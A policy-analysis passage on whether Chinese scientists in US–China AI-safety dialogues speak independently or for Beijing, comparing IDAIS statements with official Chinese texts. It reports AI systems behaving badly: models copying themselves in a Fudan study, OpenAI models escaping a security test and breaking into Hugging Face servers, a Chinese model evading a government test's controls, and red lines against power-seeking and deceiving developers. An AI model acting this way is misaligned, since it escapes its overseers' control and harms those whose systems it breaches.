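Andrew Yao's standing comes from his scientific work rather than from the state. He earned his doctorates in the United States and was teaching there in 2000 when he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He moved to Tsinghua in 2004. In 2017, he gave up his foreign citizenship and went from foreign member to full member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the academy's *Nobel laureate, Turing Award Winner Become Chinese Citizens* (2017). He now heads Tsinghua's College of AI and an institute whose undergraduate class, as Singer and colleagues note, has produced founders and researchers for some of China's leading AI companies.

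In June 2024 Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao with a letter of praise, which state media publicised. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Yao had written about his two decades of work at Tsinghua and his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", one of Xi's main slogans. Xi asked him to train more talented people and to help China become self-reliant in science and technology. Yao told China Daily that he felt "greatly inspired" (Zhao, 2024, *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*).

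The slogan and the public display of gratitude could support the view that the scientists are under control, but the dates suggest the situation is less simple. Yao had signed the IDAIS statements of October 2023 and March 2024 before Xi wrote to him, so those signatures had not turned Xi against him. He signed a third in Venice less than three months after the letter. Xinhua's account of the letter mentions education and research but not the dangers of AI, so there is little basis for reading the letter as an instruction on what to say about them.

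The letter probably gives Yao some protection, because a junior official would hesitate to discipline a man Xi has just praised. It also gives him a public relationship with Xi that he would not want to damage. He was 78 when the letter arrived and has little to gain from promotion. Two of the other signatories, He Tianxing of Tsinghua and Yang Yaodong of Peking University, were assistant professors according to the IDAIS list, with most of their careers ahead of them. If career concerns affect what people say in these meetings, the effect should appear first among the younger scientists.

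Zhang Ya-Qin has spent most of his career in companies. He came to Washington as a 20-year-old student in the mid-1980s, and he says in George Washington University's *Ya-Qin Zhang* that the move "completely transformed" his life. He then worked for Microsoft for 16 years, ran its research laboratory in Beijing, and was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. Tsinghua made him founding dean of its institute for AI industry research.

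Ya-Qin Zhang helped convene the first IDAIS meeting, and most accounts treat him as one of its leading Chinese scientists. The Institute for AI Industry Research's *Ya-Qin Zhang* describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The academy gives that title to people who are not Chinese citizens, so he appears to hold another nationality. The National Intelligence Law may therefore not bind him personally, but it does bind the university that employs him.

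### Employers, from the Party outward

The Central Party School trains the Communist Party's senior officials, and no Chinese partner in these talks is closer to the leadership. In November 2023, it held its third Track II dialogue with the Aspen Strategy Group, an American foreign policy forum, in San Francisco. Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* mentions former officials, academics and business people on both delegations. The listed subjects included security disputes and trade, but not AI. The meeting ended less than a week before Presidents Biden and Xi met near the same city. The American participants had good reason to assume that the Party would hear what was said, and presumably some of them came for that reason.

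The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It runs its own AI testing platform and has a leading role in China's main AI industry alliance. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends CAICT to foreign safety institutes as a partner on testing AI models. The same ministry oversees the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has joined Track II talks on the digital economy. Singer and colleagues report that this centre coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Staff at both bodies are state employees whose research serves the ministry, even when their meetings with foreigners are unofficial.

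The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large foreign policy think tank in Beijing. Specialists on Chinese intelligence describe it as a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, that works largely from open sources and contact with foreign scholars. Yuan Peng, an America specialist and former head of CICIR, coined the phrase "great changes unseen in a century", which is now common in official speeches, so CICIR's analysis does reach China's top leaders. From 2009, CICIR held a series of talks on cybersecurity with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. None of the IDAIS signatories lists CICIR as an employer.

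An intelligence link may matter little to some participants. Before a Track II meeting on military AI in Thailand in May 2024, a former senior American official said that somebody at every meeting was surely there to collect information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official told the defence news site DefenseScoop in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, adding that it would arrive faster through an intelligence report. This makes sense for a warning that an accident with an autonomous weapon could start a war, but less so for a discussion of how a laboratory tests its newest model, because the listener may be more interested in copying the method than in hearing about the risks.

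State-backed laboratories also take part in the dialogues. IAPS says the Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry. The laboratory has also built tests for dangerous abilities in models. It and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, were the two Chinese partners for the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's counterpart in Beijing is BAAI, which IAPS calls "closely involved" with IDAIS. Foreign safety researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley have spoken at BAAI's annual conference in China.

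Public universities give their staff more freedom in what they study than a ministry institute does, but the state appoints university leaders. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities tend to follow national ones. At Tsinghua, closeness to government varies between institutes. A theorist in Yao's institute can spend years on problems that no ministry is following, while CISS lists policy suggestions for decision-makers among its objectives. CISS had held 14 rounds of talks with Brookings by August 2026.

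Concordia AI, a private group in Beijing that calls itself a social enterprise, is the furthest from the state. It works on AI safety full time, which few of the professors do. Staff member Kwan Yee Ng helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Yoshua Bengio led. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 to brief technical staff.

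The official passports and annual travel quotas of public universities are not designed for a private organisation like Concordia, and its staff do not answer to a ministry as CAICT's do. But the intelligence and secrecy laws apply to private organisations too. Concordia's usefulness to foreigners also depends on its access to Chinese state scientists, which the authorities could restrict without closing the organisation. Its private status is therefore good evidence that the government does not assign its daily work, but weak evidence about what it would dare to publish.

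### The Beijing academy on the US Entity List

In March 2025, the United States put BAAI on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods or technology. The government reviews applications to supply BAAI with a presumption of denial, and the licence requirement for BAAI also covers some products made outside the United States. The IDAIS list of signatories includes three people from BAAI: its founding chairman Zhang HongJiang, its chairman Huang Tiejun and its director Wang Zhongyuan. At least one of them signed each of the first three IDAIS statements, the last of which came six months before BAAI was put on the Entity List.

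Federal Register's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives the official reasons. A committee of officials from the commerce, state, defence and energy departments decided that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". It also concluded that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The committee made this accusation against the two jointly, so it is unclear whether BAAI worked on models, chips or both. The notice lists the company's address on the same floor of the same building as one of BAAI's offices.

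The notice does not include the evidence, and the legal test is fairly low. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activity against American interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. That standard is enough for export control, where a government may reasonably prefer to act early, but meeting it is far from proof that BAAI is a military laboratory.

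*US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* (ABC News) quotes BAAI's protest that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution", while IAPS calls it government-backed. Both can be true, since an institute can be private in legal form and still depend on public support. In its defence, BAAI said its research was open to anyone and that it had actively taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) also reports BAAI's count of about 200 published models. These points don't answer the charge, because an army can also use a published model, and a laboratory that attends safety talks may also have defence customers.

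The protest reveals a motive for joining safety talks that has little to do with sincerity or instructions from above. The talks bring respectability, which is useful to an institute that buys American chips. Western companies have the same motive when they send staff to such meetings.

In January 2025, the Federal Register (2025) also announced the listing of Zhipu, a Beijing company that builds large language models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed in Venice. Americans can still talk to people at BAAI and Zhipu and discuss published work with them, but they would need a licence to hand over controlled technical data, and the government would probably refuse it. In practice, lawyers get involved, and cautious employers keep their staff at home.

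American officials listed these laboratories because of whom they might serve, and the listing includes no finding about what Huang or Tang believes. If BAAI did work for the Chinese military, its leaders would have had more to hide in a dialogue, but also more information to share. People who want China's armed forces to be careful with AI would rather talk to a laboratory that supplies those forces than one that does not.

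### What each side makes of the same careers

On the view that the Chinese participants are government spokesmen, these careers come close to showing it, because people who have had them have learned what the government wants to hear, and most owe it their position or their institute. Peter Jones's complaint that Beijing sends people to deliver a message applies better to a retired ambassador than to a computer scientist, but even the computer scientist runs a state-funded college.

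Supporters of the talks cite the same posts with approval. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, introduces Xue, Zeng and Yao as leaders of CnAISDA and counts their worries as good news. The argument has force, because a Chinese scientist without connections might speak more freely but could do little with what a foreigner told her. But supporters seldom acknowledge that if the three are expressing personal beliefs, their statements are a signal from China only to the extent that somebody in power agrees with them, and that their posts do not establish such agreement.

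Western delegations also include many former officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who went to Thailand with the American team, had joined the talks soon after leaving his post as the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop reports that the team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to see them again afterwards. An unnamed former official said the usual practice was to see old colleagues and "debrief over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese did the same. If a retired Chinese general prepared for a meeting this way, American critics would probably call it proof that Beijing ran the delegation.

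Similar cases on the IDAIS list include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sana Khareghani, who once headed the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. The clearest example of a serving official among the signatories is Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Singapore government body that regulates media and digital technology.

The two sides still differ in their ties to government. Colin Kahl served in the Biden administration, so with Donald Trump back in office he speaks for no one in power and can say that current policy is wrong. China has no opposition party that could return a former vice minister to office. Fu and Xiao left the foreign ministry, but they still work for institutions under the same leadership. But Kahl's distance from the current administration means that Chinese participants may learn less from him about what the White House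 will accept than Americans learn from Fu about the Chinese government's position.

These biographies are much better evidence of the participants' access and incentives than of whether their stated views are their own. They show that Xue can get a paper to the cabinet, that Yao has little to fear from a dean, and that an assistant professor has more to lose than either. But two diplomats of the same rank could leave the ministry in the same year for the same university centre, one because the ministry wants someone reliable there and the other because she is tired of delivering statements other people wrote. Their biographies would look identical, and telling them apart would require their earlier writing or a draft with someone else's corrections on it.

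## What Chinese scientists sign compared with what Beijing says

Published texts can sometimes show whether a professor is repeating the state's position or happens to agree with it. An independent expert will sometimes sign a statement that goes beyond what officials have already said, which a spokesman would not be expected to do. The comparison depends on dates, because a scientist who took a position before the government adopted it will later seem to be repeating the government.

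This comparison is an imperfect test of independence. Officials may settle a policy months before they publish it, so a signatory who seems to be ahead of Beijing may already know what is in the drafts. The joint statements are also compromises that Western participants helped write in every case. Official texts differ in authority too. A speech by Xi Jinping guides the whole system, a technical framework advises companies, and an essay in a Party journal may not commit anyone.

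### The record by date

| Date | Chinese scientists | Beijing | Scientists compared with Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Zeng Yi signs a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | No comparable text | More |
| July 2023 | Zeng tells the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction | At the same meeting, Ambassador Zhang Jun compares AI to a "runaway wild horse" | More on the danger, the same on human control |
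| October 2023 | IDAIS in Oxford: existential risk, compulsory registration, audits, shutdown | Global AI Governance Initiative: human control, testing, a UN institution | More |
| March 2024 | IDAIS in Beijing: five red lines, including self-copying and power-seeking | No comparable text | More |
| September 2024 | IDAIS in Venice: an international body, outside audits, verification | AI safety framework: future AI might copy itself and seek power | The same on the danger, more on remedies |
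| July 2025 | IDAIS in Shanghai: some existing systems already undermine human control | Premier Li Qiang and the action plan: human control, shared testing, exchange of threat information | More |
| September 2025 | No new IDAIS statement | Expanded framework: a sudden leap in intelligence, "preventing loss of control" | The same on the danger |
| July 2026 | No new IDAIS statement | Xi calls for measures to "forestall loss of control"; the World AI Cooperation Organization opens | More, in the earlier statements |
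| November 2026 | No new IDAIS statement | *Qiushi* essay: AI could threaten human survival | The same on the danger, more on remedies |

Chinese signatories described the danger from AI in stronger terms than their government did for about three years, until official writers began using largely similar terms. The signatories still go much further than the government in the responses they propose.

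The clearest early comparison is from the July 2023 Security Council meeting. According to MIRI, Zeng told the council that nobody had given superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. Zhang Jun, speaking for China, wanted people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Human control was therefore an official theme before the first IDAIS meeting, which counts somewhat in favour of the spokesman view. Zeng added the risk of extinction, having already signed the extinction statement organised by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety and a March open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

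### What the four IDAIS statements ask for

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the first IDAIS statement in English and Chinese. Four of its 19 signatories worked at institutions in mainland China: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang. The signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They asked governments to register all models above a certain capability, "including open-source copies and derivatives", and to require independent audits. They also called for any system that crossed a red line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

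The statement came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Newspapers covering the summit reported that Chinese academics had signed a statement with much the same demands, apparently this one. On 20 October, China's foreign ministry had published the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative also called for AI to stay under human control, and it supported an international institution within the United Nations. But it did not mention extinction or ask developers to satisfy a regulator before training a model.

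By March 2024 the Chinese group had grown to 13. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. The other red lines covered help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these abilities. An international audit would determine which countries' rules fell short of a global standard, and those countries would lose access to global markets.

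Six months later, similar fears appeared in the official *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, issued by the national standards committee TC260 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Two of these four fears had been red lines in March. This order of events fits poorly with a strict spokesman view. It fits the semi-autonomous expert view, and also the sanctioned channel view if the regulator was already drafting the framework that spring.

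In Venice that September, 12 signatories from mainland China agreed to the most detailed proposals so far. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives the proposals in full. Developers of the most advanced models would submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the chance of harm is low, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. Outside auditors would get access to a developer's staff, systems and records. States might eventually check one another's claims, partly through mechanisms built into AI chips.

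The proposal about chips is among the better evidence of independence in these texts. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip sold in China, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking such chips. A spokesman for Beijing would be unlikely to endorse hardware that sends information to foreigners. However, the Venice text mentions chips only as one of several methods for a later date, and a busy signatory could have signed without objecting to it.

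Tang Jie of Zhipu and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice text, and their companies build the kind of model it would regulate. Gardels nevertheless credits the text to "disinterested scientists".

Earlier signatories had placed the danger in the future, but those at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to evade their developers' controls, according to IDAIS. IDAIS's site lists 15 signatories from mainland China, including Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Their signatures bring the statement closer to the government than any of the previous three. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not listed, though two of the laboratory's research scientists are.

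BAAI and Zhipu supplied several signatories in Beijing and Venice but none in Shanghai. The United States had put both organizations on its Entity List earlier that year, which may have kept them away. Another possible reason is that the meeting's two Chinese partners were both Shanghai institutions.

### How far Beijing has come

The day after the Shanghai meeting ended, the city's annual World AI Conference released the plan that Xinhua published as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference highlights the plan's provisions for risk assessment, emergency response, shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, and a "compliance system" for open-source AI. These are all steps toward what the scientists wanted, but none sets a red line that would stop a model, and Concordia found no government body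 in charge of carrying them out.

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by saying that humans should always control AI. Concordia found the published summary of his speech very close to what he had said there in 2024. Over the same year, however, the IDAIS signatories shifted their focus from future risks to present ones.

Li also proposed an international organisation for AI. A year later, Xi (2026) announced in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* that this body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, had opened in Shanghai. The scientists in Venice had also asked for an international body, but one that would eventually help to audit safety rules and might set standards. Xi presented the new organisation mainly as an answer to developing countries and gave it no powers of inspection. The practical offers in his speech were 5,000 training places, regional centres for applying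 AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The same speech contained Xi's first known public reference to loss of control specifically in AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*. She warns against reading too much into the word "control", which in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She does not think the speech shows that Chinese leaders share the safety researchers' worry about systems with goals of their own. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributes the new tone to the progress of Chinese models, which are now so close to the best in the world that officials can no longer treat such risks as distant.

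The official text closest to the scientists' warnings appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

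Chinese signatories had made the first of these points in Shanghai 16 months earlier, and Zeng had raised the threat to survival in 2023. That does not prove Qing took anything from them. In July 2026 two OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave any official writer a new reason to worry.

Qing's remedies are much milder than the scientists'. He also wants red lines, but he would let each country choose its own form of regulation, without pressure to adopt a single template. He thinks governments should build trust by starting with topics such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is hard to reconcile with the IDAIS signatories' earlier proposal in Beijing for an international audit that could shut a country out of global markets.

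### Subjects the joint statements leave out

On military AI, Chinese officials say more than the scientists do in the IDAIS statements. Qing wrote about autonomous weapons, command systems that shorten the time for decisions, and algorithmic errors that could escalate a conflict. In September 2026, according to The Straits Times, a Chinese diplomat urged governments at the United Nations to be cautious with military AI. The IDAIS red lines cover AI that helps someone design a weapon of mass destruction, but not military use of AI. One innocent explanation is that the talks between Brookings and CISS already deal with military AI. Another is that scientists can easily get into trouble for discussing either country's armed forces. The officials avoid some of that trouble by writing about military AI in general, without mentioning the People's Liberation Army.

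Surveillance and censorship are also missing. The red line on power-seeking restricts what an AI system may do to gain power, but not what a government may do with such a system. This matters because Chinese regulators include political content under "safety". China Media Project (2025) explains that developers must file their models with the internet regulator before launch, and that official sample questions for testing models treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. China therefore already had a form of compulsory registration when the Oxford signatories asked for one. Beijing could meet that demand by adding new tests to its existing system, whereas Washington would have had to build a system first. A sceptic could fairly call this an easy request for a Chinese scientist to make. The clause about open-source copies was less easy to endorse, given how many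 Chinese companies have since released their models openly.

The statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice do not mention export controls, which suggests that the Chinese signatories were not acting as government spokesmen. American limits on the sale of advanced chips are one of Beijing's main complaints about AI. Xi objected in July 2026 to "overstretching the national security concept", and Qing repeated the point at greater length. A spokesman would be expected to press for at least a phrase about the limits. The Chinese participants may have asked for one and the Western participants refused, but it is impossible to know who removed what without the drafts. Western signatories may likewise have left out surveillance to keep the meetings going.

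These three statements do not criticise any company by name, Chinese or American. Chinese scientists have been more specific in their research. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models had copied themselves without human help. Meta's Llama succeeded in half the trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90 per cent. The title of their paper said that AI had crossed the "self-replicating red line". Pan signed the Shanghai statement the following July. Reporting that a leading Chinese company's model had done worse on a safety test than an American one shows much more independence than signing a warning about humanity, although Pan's team did not ask Alibaba to withdraw the model.

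### What they say at home

Comparing the two versions of the Oxford statement gives a first check on whether scientists warn foreigners about extinction to please them and say something else in Chinese. On the central danger, the Chinese version is at least as strong as the English one, since AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English text and will (将) pose one in the Chinese. In English, developers should demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must do so to obtain the regulator's approval. The Chinese text is softer in one place. The English text warns that even well-behaved AI could "disempower existing institutions", and the Chinese text replaces "institutions" with the vaguer "social mechanisms" (社会机制), which sounds less like a warning to the Party.

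Yao has also given the warning in person. In July 2024, the month after Xi's letter of praise, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI posed three kinds of danger: larger versions of familiar cyber risks, social upheaval, and a threat to human survival. His audience included Chinese officials and executives, and the safety framework did not mention self-copying AI until two months later. According to MIRI, he spoke of "existential risks" again in June 2025 and predicted that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

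Yao's consistency makes it unlikely that he presents different views to foreign and Chinese audiences. It is weaker evidence that he was defying anyone. The conference is a state showcase, and the premier opened it that year. Organisers of international meetings in China are supposed to check speakers' topics beforehand, so someone had presumably judged a talk on the survival of humanity acceptable.

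Other scientists have since said similar things on the same stage. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned in a 2025 speech there that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human forecasts and control. He added that rushing AI into use might give a company or country a temporary advantage while weakening human oversight. Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. Because he first did so after the briefing, his case is harder to interpret than Yao's. He may have persuaded the Politburo, or he may have learned from it what it wanted to hear.

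### Disagreement among Chinese experts

Chinese experts disagree about AI risk more than one would expect if the state were dictating a single message. Zeng, at one end of the range, told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which CAICT gives loss of control "medium-low priority". CAICT rates the harm as very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommends long-term monitoring. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, seems more worried about misuse, and warned in 2025 that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two of his staff nevertheless signed the Shanghai statement that same week. Either CAICT tolerates some internal disagreement or it sees no conflict between signing a warning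 and ranking the risk fairly low.

Dong Ting of CISS argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that outsiders should run repeatable safety tests and that cryptography can let them confirm what a developer did without seeing its model. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but Dong goes somewhat further by treating a developer's own assurances as inadequate.

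Commentators at the other end regard Western talk of AI risk as a way of holding China back. They responded in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the state-backed tabloid called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang dismissed Amodei's claims about China as "hostile" and "groundless". Two days later, the tabloid published Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), which cites Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China.

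Xiang had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had written that his measures, if well executed, would slow China enough to significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese reader could doubt a safety proposal that came with that claim without being a propagandist. The suspicion also extends beyond Amodei's essay. A commentary in China-US Focus treats the power of Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of Western "technological hegemony" and a strategic opening for China.

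The state's own writers present AI risk both as a real danger and as a reason to criticise the United States. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on *Qiushi*'s website, that loss of control was a real risk. He compared OpenAI's models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, and he blamed the United States for leaving safety to the market. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely and gave the sceptic Yann LeCun's view, but he quoted no Chinese scientist. This is some evidence that Beijing has not cultivated Yao and Zeng to carry this message, since a Chinese-language article on the subject would be a natural place to quote them.

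Zeng, CAICT and Xiang disagree about how serious the risk is and what motivates the Americans, which is evidence against a single script. That evidence is limited, because none of them blames a decision by China's leaders, and it is useful to Beijing at different times to have experts call AI a threat to humanity or an American pretext.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open-source models

In February 2025, just before the French government's AI summit, Fu Ying shared a panel in Paris with Yoshua Bengio, with whom she had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. According to the BBC, Fu thanked Bengio for the international safety report he had led and admitted that she had not finished the Chinese translation, which she said ran to about 400 pages. She then defended open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, inspect and change. She argued that openness gives people a better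 chance to find and fix problems, while the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals can use open models too, but conceded that the Chinese model DeepSeek was easier to check for safety problems than ChatGPT.

Fu's argument suited the Chinese government very well, and the foreign ministry could have written much the same remarks. DeepSeek had astonished the industry three weeks earlier, and its openness was a large part of its appeal abroad. Xi later endorsed open source in his Shanghai speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, calls the worldwide popularity of Chinese open-source tools a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

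She may also have believed what she said. Many Western researchers, including LeCun, defend open models on similar grounds, and later events have given the argument some support. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI to investigate the OpenAI break-in because more restricted American models had proved less useful. There is also evidence for Bengio's side, since in August 2026 another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the controls of a British government test.

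The Beijing statement, which Fu had signed eleven months earlier, makes her position harder to defend. It called for governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", but no government has such a lever once a company has released a model for anyone to download. Fu might reply that no model available in 2025 was dangerous enough for this to matter, which is a respectable answer but leaves open what should happen when one is. The Beijing statement, the first that Fu signed, also leaves out the Oxford demand to register open-source copies. We cannot safely attribute that omission to her, because executives from Zhipu and ByteDance joined at the same meeting and had commercial reasons to dislike the demand.

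The exchange therefore cannot show whether Fu was expressing a belief or serving an interest, but a change in Chinese policy might. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. If it does and Fu keeps defending openness, she will have shown that the view is her own. If she starts supporting restriction in the same month, few people will believe that her earlier view was her own. American companies that keep their models closed deserve the same suspicion, because they often say that release would be unsafe and they also make money by selling access.

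### Whether the state permits scientists to go further

Someone who thinks the state is in control can accept all of this evidence and still argue that the state lets scientists go beyond the official line because it finds this useful. Warnings from eminent scientists make China look responsible. In 2023 they also did little to hold China back, because the most advanced models were American and the strictest red lines would mostly have stopped American companies. The government could watch how foreigners responded and adopt whatever it liked.

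Much of the record supports this objection. The day after Zeng spoke to the Security Council about human extinction, Global Times published his remarks. Chinese officials met the IDAIS scientists in Beijing and again in Shanghai, and the organisers describe the officials at the Beijing meeting as enthusiastic about the red lines. Chinese scientists plainly know that they have permission to go beyond published policy on this subject.

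But the fact that the signatories were allowed to speak doesn't show who chose their words. If the government were using them to test its own ideas, the proposals that went beyond existing policy should mostly be ones it was considering. The red lines on self-copying and power-seeking fit that explanation, since the same fears appeared in an official framework within six months. But the main official texts have not since included the demands for international audits, penalties through market access, checks built into chips or a third of research spending to go to safety. Several of these demands also conflict with the insistence on national sovereignty in Qing's essay, so the government would have had little reason to float them.

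Western participants may have supplied those demands, and the Chinese may have accepted them because nobody was likely to act on them. This explanation doesn't require instructions from Beijing or strong conviction from the signatories, and it would apply equally to some of the Westerners. A scientist might sign a statement with twelve recommendations because she cares about three of them. The signatories' earlier writing helps show which ones they care about. Zeng had written about extinction, Pan about self-copying and Yao about deception. There is little evidence that any of them felt strongly about conditional access to markets.

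The same demands have become harder to meet as Chinese models have improved. In March 2024 Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the red line against AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and help. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The company could argue that its staff will approve each step, and American laboratories that use AI to build better AI will need the same argument.

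## What people who were in the room report

People who attended the meetings know more about who argued for which sentence in a joint statement, and how freely each participant spoke, than the statements and participants' biographies can show. Peter Jones found that the Chinese participants in such meetings only deliver a message, while R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass of the Brookings talks describe a real exploration of shared problems. Participants in the Brookings series have explained its methods at some length, so readers can check parts of their account.

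### How the Brookings and CISS talks work

At a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian said the series grew out of a session on AI at the July 2019 World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security meeting. Brookings then asked Fu Ying, she said, about starting a US-China dialogue on AI and national security. At the same event Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, traced them to his own conversation with "a very senior leader". Xiao's version has more detail. If she is right, the first approach came from the American side, and the Chinese government allowed the series but did not initiate it.

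The first round met that October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year. The teams met online during the pandemic and otherwise mostly in neutral countries. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a CSIS brief on a project the Washington think tank ran with Brookings, explains why many such talks have moved to third countries. Chinese experts fear that American border officers will question them about their links to the government. Americans fear detention, especially since China held two Canadians from 2018 to 2021. Meeting abroad also spares CISS the approvals it would need to host the meeting at home.

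Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series while at Brookings, thought the most useful memos were about how AI can fail. He reasoned that if American officers believe the Chinese do not understand these failures, they will expect a reckless rival and have a reason to cut corners themselves. A competent Chinese memo removes that reason, but it doesn't show that its writers are independent, because a ministry can read and approve a memo before it leaves Beijing.

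Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote short hypothetical cases to get the Chinese and American teams "out of our scripts". In a typical case, an AI-enabled weapon does something that nobody intended. She wrote the cases so that readers could not tell whether the weapon was Chinese or American, which let the teams discuss the accident without having to defend their countries. One of the first cases involved nuclear weapons, and she found that both sides were ready to talk about it.

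Later, when the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in games about a mistake that might escalate into a larger war. The two delegations took turns writing the cases, and Schneider learned from their choice of subjects because each side wrote about what it feared most.

A ministry would find it hard to script a game in which a delegate's next move depends on what an American teammate has just suggested. If Schneider's description is accurate, the Chinese participants were doing more than delivering statements. But because the weapon's nationality was hidden, neither Chinese nor American delegates faced a situation in which they might have had to criticise their own country's military. The games can therefore show that the Chinese participants think for themselves about accidents, but they can't show whether those participants would think as independently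 about their own government.

Meserole also credited dinners and side conversations, and the agreement to keep the talks private at first. He remembered that a few years passed before the group published anything, but Fu Ying and John Allen, then the president of Brookings, published a description of the first three rounds in 2020. The mistake is small, but Meserole was one of the founders, and most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from similar recollections.

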